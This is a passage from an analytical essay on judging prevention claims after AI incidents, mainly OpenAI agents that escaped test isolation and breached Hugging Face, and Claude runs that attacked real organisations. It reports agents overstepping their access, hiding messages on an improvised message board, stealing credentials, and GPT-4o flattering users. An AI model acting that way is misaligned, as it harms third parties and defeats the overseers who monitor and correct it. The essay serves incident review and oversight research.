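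They did have GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and agents running on Sol did most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three investigators could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol's analysis also tended to take the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised a plainly malicious and deceptive change to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was either.

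Wijk and colleagues say they saw no specific case of Sol lying to them but cannot rule it out. The model had cooperated with the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues also say, correctly, that people could not have read this much material in the time available. Negative findings, such as the finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, are the most exposed to bias in Sol's reading, because an overly charitable reading would produce them too. Counts of messages and agents depend less on how charitably Sol read the material, but they still depend on Sol having classified them correctly.

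### Criticism and credit

Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for bringing in outsiders but object to almost all the terms: the investigation had only three people and six days, fuller data came only late on, the investigators had no access to the main model, and the period they could examine left out weeks of relevant activity. Their main complaint is that a company with money and reputation at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw." Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has similarly written in public that people should not have to depend on companies volunteering.

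The investigators also praised how OpenAI treated them, calling the exercise an "excellent precedent." According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them speak at length with nine of its researchers, and raised their rate limit for its models tenfold. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. Some of their praise is to be expected from people who hope to be invited back, as they concede in a footnote. But OpenAI did confirm a result that made its first sample look bad and then supplied a better sample, though no rule required it to.

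None of that goodwill helps with the prevention claims, since the agreed questions left safeguards out.

### Comparing accounts from different parties

A reviewer without access can still compare accounts from parties that kept separate records and had different interests. In the July incident, the best match came on July 20. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both found the same two stolen credentials, and OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the address of an internal OpenAI server and the outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. Neither company knew of the connection when it gathered its evidence, so neither could have fitted its records to the other's.

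The timelines mostly agree as well. In a passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it recovered actions by the attacker from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. The end date matches OpenAI's, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read also show the agents losing access that day. The start is about six hours before the time by which OpenAI says agents were running code in the Modal customer's workload. The two times are compatible, since the agents may have spent those hours reaching that workload. To work out how much warning a monitor could have given the customer, an assessor would need to know what happened in between.

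Later agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, according to a July 29 report in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's short notice of July 16 is more independent, because the company published it before knowing whose agents were involved. The notice describes an intrusion driven "end to end" by AI, which fits OpenAI's later account.

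Hugging Face has its own interests. A company that has been breached looks better if the attacker was extraordinary. Its business also includes hosting openly available models, and it credits one of them with deciphering most of the attacker's disguised commands. The company says in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that it withheld details such as live credentials and internal server names. Any victim would do the same, and those details have little bearing on whether OpenAI's monitor would have worked.

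Two texts can seem to confirm each other when they repeat the same source. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) and OpenAI's technical report both say that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. But Willison built the timeline from a video of OpenAI's own conference talk, so both accounts come from OpenAI.

### Anthropic and its test supplier

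Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own hacking tests after OpenAI's July disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports three incidents, spread over six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, in which Claude broke into real organisations. An outside supplier, Irregular, had built the tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did.

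Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, followed in mid-August and agrees with Anthropic's post on the basic facts of the most serious case. Nobody had meant the models to have open internet access, a made-up company in the test shared its name with a real website, and Claude got into the real company's database. These facts reflect badly on both companies, so a reviewer can accept them with some confidence.

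The two accounts differ on how many problems there were. Irregular writes that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that "human oversight" had let the name clash through. Anthropic describes three scenarios, and the name clash explains only one of them. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran, and in the third, a model that could not reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others. Irregular says it is concentrating on the first incident, but someone who read only its summary would think a better check on company names might have solved most of the problem.

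The companies also stress different parts of the instructions. Irregular points out that it had told the models where in the test network to find their target, and that a few went elsewhere "despite receiving no such instructions." Anthropic points out that the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. Both can be true, but Irregular's emphasis puts more of the fault on the model, while Anthropic's puts more of it on the test.

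Anthropic's description of the cause changed over the summer. On July 30 it cited a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and, elsewhere in the same post, a misconfiguration, without saying whose. A day later Fortune (2026) attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. By August 31, Anthropic was describing the cause, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), as a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment." OpenAI, another Irregular customer with a similar incident, also described a misconfigured test environment, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The two customers' agreement is weak evidence that the fault lay in the supplier's environment, because both would prefer it to be there.

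The first wording may have been the best. Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up "to prevent future misunderstandings." It also defends controlled internet access as sometimes critical to a realistic test, an argument Johnson (2026) highlights at the top of *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. A supplier that treats some access as normal and a customer that assumes there is none could easily misunderstand each other. Whether the cause was a misunderstanding or a configuration error affects any prevention claim, because a written agreement on the set-up would address a misunderstanding, while a configuration error calls for someone to test the isolation before each run.

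Irregular, the supplier, says it waited to publish its post until its customers had made their statements "out of respect for their respective processes." By then, the customers' versions had been in the news for over two weeks.

Anthropic later corrected its July review, which had relied on an AI search that missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. In August, staff found those transcripts while gathering records for METR's planned independent review, and identified a fourth incident. It dated from January, although the July post had put the earliest incidents in April. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Even a count that sounds exhaustive, such as the 141,006 records in the July review, is of little use unless the reader knows how the company chose which records to include.

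Anthropic also took back part of its explanation. In July it had written that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. It now says "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed." It changed its mind partly because of an experiment of the kind that METR and Redwood could not do. It restarted Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, from points in the recorded run, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Clearer information would have been a promising safeguard if false belief had been the whole cause, but the experiment makes that doubtful. Anthropic blames the original mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly, which is a fair excuse and a good reason to treat any company's first account as provisional.

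### Critics and sellers

Critics of AI companies have interests too. Plaintiffs need the missing safeguard to look cheap and obvious, and journalists need readers. Jackson and Ford write that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face "to obtain the answers," but the investigators whose work they were describing had concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This small error makes the story simpler, but it does not affect their criticism of the terms.

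Sellers of security products have the most obvious conflict of interest. After Hugging Face published the stages of the intrusion, Elastic, which sells security software, matched each one to detection rules that customers "can enable today." Elastic says its rules "already watch those types of behaviors," but it doesn't claim that they would have flagged this intrusion, let alone stopped it. It also chose which rules to present after it knew what the attacker had done. A seller may still be right, and customers can test Elastic's rules, which they can't do with OpenAI's monitor. It helps to ask for a result from before the incident, or from someone who doesn't sell the product.

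### What silence means

The evidence a reviewer wants is often missing. OpenAI says its monitor would have paged staff a day early but gives no false alarm rate for that week. Should a reader assume the rate was bad?

Economists have a well-known argument that the answer is yes, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose companies know how good their products are, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent but cannot lie. The company with the best result will publish it. Buyers then know that no silent company has the best result, so they lower their opinion of all the silent ones. That gives the second-best company a reason to publish, then the third, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. Buyers who follow this reasoning will treat silence as the worst possible news.

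The argument depends on the audience knowing that the company has the information. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that when investors do not know this, bad news stays hidden even if everyone reasons perfectly. Some managers are silent because they have nothing to report, and investors cannot tell them from managers who are hiding something. Silence therefore lowers investors' estimate of the company's value, but not all the way to the worst case. Managers whose news is worse than that estimate do better by keeping quiet.

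People tend to judge a company too favourably when it withholds information. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the guesser, then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for being accurate, and the sender earned more when the guess was high. By Grossman and Milgrom's argument, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1. They revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and this earned them more because guessers who saw no number guessed too high. Guessers did better when they got feedback after each round, but readers of incident reports seldom get any because the withheld records rarely come out.

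A hypothetical example shows how much the reason for silence matters. Suppose there are 1,000 test results on safety measures, half favourable and half unfavourable, and companies publish 90 percent of the favourable ones and 20 percent of the unfavourable ones.

- Published: 450 favourable and 100 unfavourable.
- Withheld: 50 favourable and 400 unfavourable.

If a reader finds no published result, the result is one of the 450 that were withheld, and only 50 of those are favourable. This lowers the chance that it is favourable from 50 percent to 11 percent.

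Now suppose that confidentiality independently blocks half of what the companies would have published, whatever the result. They publish 225 favourable and 50 unfavourable results, and withhold 275 favourable and 450 unfavourable ones. The chance that a withheld result is favourable is 275 out of 725, or 38 percent. Silence still suggests an unfavourable result, but much less strongly. The same calculation applies to Dye's case if half the companies never ran the test and would have had the same mix of results.

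This result depends on confidentiality applying independently of whether a result is favourable. If confidentiality instead blocks half of the unfavourable results and none of the favourable ones, companies publish 450 favourable and 50 unfavourable results. The chance that a withheld result is favourable then drops to 10 percent, slightly lower than with no confidentiality at all. A reviewer should therefore check whether a company applies confidentiality consistently. The claim is less credible if the company publishes detailed figures for one safeguard but withholds the same figures for another.

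The starting estimate also matters. In the first version of the example, a reader who was 80 percent confident of a favourable result before noticing the silence would end at 33 percent, not 11.

The investigators in the July case had agreed in advance not to assess the safeguards, so their silence on the subject is not evidence of whether the safeguards work. OpenAI's silence about false alarms is more informative. A company whose monitor pages its security team must know roughly how many pages the monitor sends, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI has no figure for the monitor it runs now. It may never have calculated one for the July runs, because that would have meant reviewing a huge number of harmless transcripts. It may also worry about helping someone evade the monitor, though an overall rate would reveal little. A reader should become somewhat more doubtful that the monitor could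 have picked out the July agents without many false alarms. How much more doubtful depends largely on whether OpenAI ever measured the false alarm rate on the July runs, which it could disclose without publishing the result.

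## Keeping knowledge of the outcome out of the judgement

Everyone who reviews a prevention claim about the July incident knows how the incident ended. That knowledge can distort a review through hindsight bias and *outcome bias*, which makes a decision look worse because it turned out badly, even to a reviewer who knows exactly what the odds were.

Some parts of a prevention claim require knowledge of the outcome. For example, working out whether a monitor would have flagged the agents requires looking at what they went on to do. But the same knowledge biases judgements about what people would have done, such as how an engineer would have interpreted an alert at the time, or whether a sensible company would have paid for the safeguard beforehand.

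### The experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) is a reprint of the 1975 paper that started this research. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist, gave students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage. The others, divided into four groups, also read a sentence giving the outcome, which was false for three of the groups. All the students then estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been.

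In one run, students who were not told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. Across six such runs, readers who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than readers who had not in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff also asked students how much each fact in the passage had mattered. Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. This result bears most directly on incident reviews, where much of the argument is over which early facts were important.

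Trying to ignore the ending barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students guessed what other students who had not seen an ending would say, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A reviewer deciding what OpenAI's on-call staff should have seen in June has much the same task.

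Hindsight bias has a moderate effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), called the effect small, but its correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 figure. The 2004 review also found weaker effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so the bias may be somewhat weaker in incident reviews.

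A public atlas of replications lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiments. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when all comparisons were pooled. The other failure, from 2024, may be an earlier account of the same work, since it also looked at depressive symptoms and its author describes the result in almost the same words. Hindsight bias is probably real on average, but it is not strong or consistent enough for anyone to dismiss a critic's argument just by naming it.

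The evidence for outcome bias has held up better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that, the students were told, kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, the average gap was 0.70.

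Twenty people is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). They found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. One likely reason is that each of their participants saw only one ending, whereas many of the original students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. The effect was still about 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error, among people who said outcomes should not count.

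Baron and Hershey also explain that reviewers can fairly use the outcome when they can't see what the decision-maker knew. A bad result is then some evidence of a bad decision, and stronger evidence if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Outsiders judging OpenAI are partly in that position. Reviewers have less justification for relying on the outcome as a company publishes more about what its staff knew and why they acted as they did.

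Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, ran the experiment closest to a real dispute over a safeguard. In their scenario, a city with a drawbridge must decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when no boats run, in case ice or debris blocks the river. The operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring one is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10 percent.

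In an experiment with 76 Stanford students, some heard the case as a planning hearing before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24 percent) voted that the city should hire an operator. The rest heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 29 of 51 (57 percent) found that the city should have hired one. Part of the gap may come from the format, since a trial invites people to assign blame. The students at the trial were also told as a fact that an operator would have prevented the flood. The experiment therefore shows a bias in judging whether a precaution was worth its cost, but it doesn't test whether people also overrate how well the precaution would have worked.

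### How the bias gets into a prevention claim

Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to foresee Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, but staff at the time had to pick out what it calls warning signs from everything else their tools reported. OpenAI does not say how many other alerts its hacking tests set off in June, or how many of those were harmless, so the one that mattered seems to readers to have been the only one.

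In the technical report, OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article by a company that advises security teams, quotes OpenAI with "should" in place of "could." This changes a statement that an earlier response was possible into a claim that staff got it wrong, and that claim needs evidence about what the signals looked like in June.

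Hindsight also benefits companies, because once the path of an incident is known, a safeguard that blocks it looks certain to have worked. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. An agent that met the safeguard might have tried a different path instead of stopping.

For example, according to OpenAI's July timeline, responders found after an outage on July 4 that agents had taken over an internal service. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the weaknesses the agents had used and withdrew a login that many of them shared, and on July 7 it restarted the tests. By July 8, agents had found a new way to leave one another messages, and on July 9 one reached the internet through a different flaw. If OpenAI had put the July 5 fixes in place in June, they would have blocked the June takeover, and someone writing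 a post-mortem on July 7 could truthfully have said so, but the fixes did not prevent the events of July 8 and 9.

The same caution applies to a monitor that a company has improved with the incident in mind, because that monitor can be expected to do well on that incident.

### The objection from safety science

Some accident researchers, of whom Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel are the best known, think that reviewers should avoid this kind of counterfactual altogether. They object that a statement like "they should have stopped the test" describes a world in which there was no accident and does not explain what people did in this one. According to Dekker, people at work mostly do what makes sense to them given what they know, what they are trying to achieve and what else needs their attention. Hollnagel adds that the shortcuts that occasionally end in an accident are the same ones that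 get the work done on other days.

A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes David Woods and colleagues as saying that knowing the outcome "trivializes the situation confronting the practitioners." The commentary contrasts two ways of making hospitals safer. One is to trace past errors to their causes and remove those causes. The other is to try to understand the pressures and limits that staff work under and make the important ones easier to see. Its writer prefers the second but concedes that hindsight threatens both, because it also distorts ideas about which information would have stood out to staff.

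The objection is right about explanation, but it isn't a reason to stop making claims about prevention. A company with a fixed budget has to choose between a monitor, better isolation and more people on call, and its choice depends on what it believes each would do in a future incident. Past incidents are some of the best evidence for such beliefs, and a company that refused to ask what a monitor would have done in July would be left to choose on instinct.

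The objection still limits claims that depend on what people would have done. If the on-call staff let the hacking test go on after the June 27 alert because such tests set off alerts like that all the time, they would probably have responded the same way to a new monitor that sent more alerts. If they thought they had no authority to stop a colleague's test, a rule giving them that authority might have been enough. Readers can't judge whether either measure would have prevented the incident until someone explains why the staff let the test continue, and OpenAI gives no explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no reasoning from OpenAI's employees at all.

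The objection applies much less to a safeguard that blocks actions automatically, because nobody has to interpret anything. A rule can also reduce the need for interpretation. Wohlstetter concluded from Pearl Harbor that no method will provide certainty about the signals, so "our plans must work without it." OpenAI's new 30-minute rule fits that advice because it makes a pause the default, and staff no longer have to foresee a disaster to stop it. It is uncertain whether people would have followed the rule in July.

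### What the testers' doubts were worth

OpenAI has described one decision of this kind in some detail. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what staff knew before the launch. The automated tests mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers who talked with the model to judge its behavior said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call."

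The decision is easy to criticise once the outcome is known. OpenAI informally calls its testers' work "vibe checks," and Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to let the measured results "overrule" them. OpenAI agrees, writing that "looking back," the testers were hinting at something important.

The testers had not named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. How useful their hint was in April depends on how often they felt the same unease about updates that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI doesn't say. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of every 100 updates are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10.

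- If they also feel uneasy about 36 of the 90 good updates, then 8 out of 44 doubtful updates are bad, or 18 percent.
- If they feel uneasy about only 9 of the good ones, then 8 out of 17 are bad, or 47 percent.

In the first case, most doubts come to nothing, and a manager who overrode one would usually be right. Delaying a doubtful update would still be worthwhile on average if releasing a bad one does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless delay. In the second case, a bad release would only have to do about twice as much harm. The good test results would somewhat lower the odds that the update was bad in both cases. But a week's delay to a personality update does a company little harm, while a model that feeds people's anger could do some of them real harm, so waiting may have been the better choice even if the doubts were weak evidence. Someone could have made this argument on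 April 23, without knowing what happened next.

A second criticism needs even less hindsight. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged flattery, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured flattery.

Such a test would not necessarily have prevented the release. OpenAI did not then treat problems with a model's general behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, although it did treat some other safety risks that way. It might have overruled a poor score for flattery, as it overruled its testers' doubts. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to block launches over behaviour, even based on testers' impressions. Together, these two changes would plausibly have stopped the April update. They would also have delayed some harmless updates, and OpenAI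 gives no estimate of how many. Even a full record would be short, because OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

### Would ordinary controls have stopped the July breach?

Several security experts have said that OpenAI lacked basic protections. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a "classic security isolation/segregation failure" of a kind the field has known about for over 30 years. Jake Williams, quoted by IANS, calls OpenAI's failure to monitor more closely "nothing short of negligence." Jessica Hebenstreit, also quoted by IANS, sees a "lack of controls that could have prevented this."

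The experts all wrote after August 26, when the path of the attack was public. A fair test of such statements is whether the expert could have pointed on July 7 to an existing rule that OpenAI was breaking.

Horatau's main point does not depend on hindsight. OpenAI kept the agents in separate containers but let them all reach one internal service, which had its own access to the network, and many of them logged in to it with the same credentials. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder warned against both in 1975, advising that each program get only the access it needs and that users share as few mechanisms as possible, because anything shared can carry information from one to another. OpenAI now lists limited access and separation among the "core security fundamentals." It says in its defence that some tests needed software from outside, and that its controls balanced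 security and usefulness as it understood the threat at the time.

The rule is old, so OpenAI could have chosen the control in advance. That doesn't show the control would have worked, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new runs before July 7, and the agents still got out. It left the shared service in place until after the breach, so nobody has seen how these agents behave without it. Removing the service would have closed the route they took, but they were good at finding others.

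Williams's complaint rests on what OpenAI knew before the breach. By July 5, the security team had found that agents had taken over the service, and Williams faults it for not then adding enough monitoring to notice the next attempt. This matches a 2012 guide to handling incidents from the American standards agency NIST, which noted that attackers often return to a system they have already breached and that recovery often includes closer logging or monitoring. The criticism is fair, but "negligence" is a stronger charge. It depends on how likely and how harmful another break-out looked on July 5, which is the kind of estimate that Kamin and Rachlinski's students got wrong after the flood.

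Hebenstreit's statement can't be tested as quoted, because it doesn't say which controls were missing. The IANS article ends with specific advice, some old and some new. Limiting each agent's access is a decades-old practice, but comparing the behaviour of many agents across separate runs, to catch them sharing credentials, looks like a lesson learned in July. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation, so few companies would have had a written rule for it. OpenAI had more warning than most, because one of its teams had seen agents passing messages in May.

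### A procedure, and how well it works

A reviewer can do several things to limit the effect of knowing the outcome:

1. For each date that matters, write down what each group of staff knew, using only records from that date or earlier.
2. Count the similar alerts that came to nothing.
3. Give the file, cut off at that date, to some assessors who don't know what happened next.
4. Mix in files from cases where nothing happened.
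5. Before settling on a verdict, write out the best argument for the opposite one.

Warnings about the bias are not on the list because they seem to do very little. Kamin and Rachlinski had a judge remind one group of students that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of other ways events might have gone. In that group, 56 percent found against the city, compared with 58 percent of those who heard no such advice. Earlier studies they review found that urging people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers also failed. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect" but that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might help.

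One recent exception is *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), which asked people to rate an offender's risk of reoffending. Raising awareness of the bias worked for 52 novices, and 49 professionals showed no significant bias to begin with. But the study had three conditions, so each had only about 16 professionals if the groups were equal. A comparison that small would miss a hindsight effect of average size roughly four times out of five, so it would be unwise to assume that experienced security engineers are immune.

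For the first step, records from the time are much better than interviews. Fischhoff describes a study that asked students, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, to estimate the chances of various events. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An engineer who says in August "I was worried in June" may be sincere but wrong, and a message from June would show whether they were worried then.

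Hiding the outcome is the only step that removes the cause of hindsight bias. The legal scholars David Wexler and Robert Schopp proposed doing this in trials by having jurors judge the defendant's care before hearing the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to eliminate the bias completely, but that it would be very hard to do, since jurors at a trial can guess that something went wrong. The July incident presents the same difficulty because almost everyone in computer security has heard of it. An organiser could change the names and details, or use engineers from another industry. An AI model trained only on text from before July 2026 might work as an extra assessor, though it may not judge alerts the way a tired engineer does.

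The fourth step matters because an assessor who is given only one file will suspect a disaster, even without knowing what happened in July. Suppose that 20 engineers each read the June 27 alert along with nine harmless ones from the same month. If 15 of them would stop the test over the June 27 alert and about 14 would stop it over a typical harmless one, the alert gave staff almost no useful information, and a policy of acting on such alerts would have stopped most tests. If 15 would still stop it over the June 27 alert but only two over a typical harmless one, the critics have a strong case. OpenAI could run this exercise in a week, but outsiders can't, because they don't have the harmless alerts or know how many there were.

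A reviewer can write the opposite case alone. Studies that reduced hindsight bias this way made people state or list their reasons, and Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own instructions failed because students only had to imagine alternatives. Someone who thinks the June decision was reckless should write down that the agents were taking a hacking test, that such a test produces suspicious activity, and that nobody outside OpenAI was known to have been harmed. Someone who believes OpenAI's paging claim should write down that responders had already traced one alert to agents misusing an internal service and had let the tests continue.

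## Tracing the steps from detection to prevention

On June 27, OpenAI's responders received an alert, traced it to the right test, and let the test continue, so the detection prevented nothing. A reviewer who thinks a monitor would have flagged the breach still has to identify each step needed after the flag, and judge how likely it was, before concluding that the monitor would have prevented the breach.

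### Six steps and their probabilities

For a safety measure that works by alerting people, six things have to go right:

1. The measure covers the system where the trouble starts.
2. It flags the activity.
3. The flag reaches a person in time.
4. That person decides to stop the activity.
5. The stop works.
6. The harm does not come by another route.

The chance of prevention is the product of the six probabilities, as long as each one is *conditional*, meaning it assumes all the earlier steps succeeded. This matters most for the decision to stop, where the probability needed is how often staff would stop a hacking test after a page about agents like these. That may be quite different from how often they act on pages in general.

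Take an invented monitor with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, in the order of the list. Five of the six look good, but multiplied together they come to 28 percent. Some changes help much more than others:

| Change to the invented example | Chance of prevention |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| The monitor never misses (0.95 becomes 1) | 29% |
| Coverage, flagging and reaching a person are all certain | 36% |
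| Staff decide to stop 90% of the time instead of 50% | 50% |

The 36 percent figure is the one to compare with OpenAI's paging claim. Accepting that claim in full means accepting that the monitor was running, that it flagged the agents and that the page went out in time. The claim doesn't cover any later step.

Reviewers rarely have conditional figures. A company is more likely to have separate averages, such as a detection rate from one test, the share of pages that staff acted on last year, and a success rate from shutdown drills. If the six figures in the example are averages like these, and nobody knows how often the failures occur together, the chance of prevention could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent.

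The chance of prevention can't exceed 50 percent, because staff would stop the activity in only half of all cases. It reaches 50 percent if every other failure happens in cases where staff would have done nothing anyway. But the other five failure rates add up to 55 percent, so if those failures barely overlap, they could affect every case where staff would have acted, and the chance of prevention would be zero. If staff would stop the activity in 90 percent of cases, the range becomes 35 to 80 percent, so even the worst case is better than the original 28 percent.

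The failures can be positively or negatively correlated. Blatant misconduct is easier to flag and to take seriously, which raises the chance that both happen. A more sensitive monitor catches more but also sends more alerts, and staff who get many alerts may take each one less seriously.

A flag also has to reach the right person. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that the evidence in this incident was split by job. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd model behaviour, a security tool could register suspicious logins, and the internal service's operator could see a fault, but each sign suggested a different response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, faults OpenAI's monitoring for not alerting the researchers running the test. The June alert did reach security responders,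 so whether it counts as having reached the right person depends on who had the authority and knowledge to act.

### What OpenAI did with earlier warnings

The best public evidence on the decision to stop is how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings they had. They had at least four between May and July, and almost everything known about them comes from OpenAI, because the terms METR and Redwood agreed to did not cover the company's investigation process.

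Around May 26, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. OpenAI does not report what the team did next. Mowshowitz concludes that the team chose not to halt the work or tell more senior staff, which goes a little beyond the evidence. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders of the July response, so the news had not reached them by then, but the team may have told someone else.

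On June 27, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network and raised an alert. Responders worked out that agents in ExploitGym were using an internal service both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They knew this when the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. But they had apparently missed a more serious problem, which was that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. OpenAI first mentions responders finding that on July 5.

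Staff interrupted the tests on July 5, but only after the agents' activity took the service offline. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, had a rebuilt service running less than six hours later, and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. The leaders of this response did not know the board existed, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier.

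Singh warns that people can treat a repair as enough reason to continue, even if nobody has considered what the earlier failures mean for the test as a whole. He draws on sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which described how people came to accept technical problems by repeatedly judging the risks manageable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The order of events at OpenAI fits that pattern, but nobody has published what staff said when they approved the restart, and Singh says only that their grounds for proceeding need scrutiny.

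The July 19 alert led to a lasting stop. At 12:03, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the systems that control access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. That was about five and a half hours after the alert, though OpenAI describes it as "shortly after investigating the initial alert." Between the alert and the response, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine underneath their test environment.

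Completing the shutdown took even longer. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models had been shut down, but on July 29 they shut down another version they had since found.

In the summary post published the same day as the technical report, OpenAI writes that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, not just that they "could have." IANS quoted the same wording, so the stronger statement appears to be OpenAI's own. OpenAI is admitting a problem with the response process, which makes it harder to argue that the only thing missing in July was a monitor.

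### Would an earlier page have led to a stop?

One of the four warnings led to a lasting stop. If the four were random draws from the same process, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent, so the count alone is nearly useless and the details are more helpful.

The June 27 alert most closely resembles the page that OpenAI says its monitor would have sent. A page on July 8 or 9 would have told the security team that agents in a hacking test were leaving messages for one another and getting out of their isolation. Responders already knew something very similar in June, and the test continued.

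But by July 8 staff had also found an administrator-level break-in and spent two days closing it. Another escape so soon after the restart would have been harder to dismiss as normal for a hacking test. The monitor could also have shown them the agents' reasoning. On July 9, an agent that had just got into the Modal customer's workload wrote "Bingo arbitrary code execution in Modal sandbox!" An engineer would have found that message harder to dismiss than a network scan.

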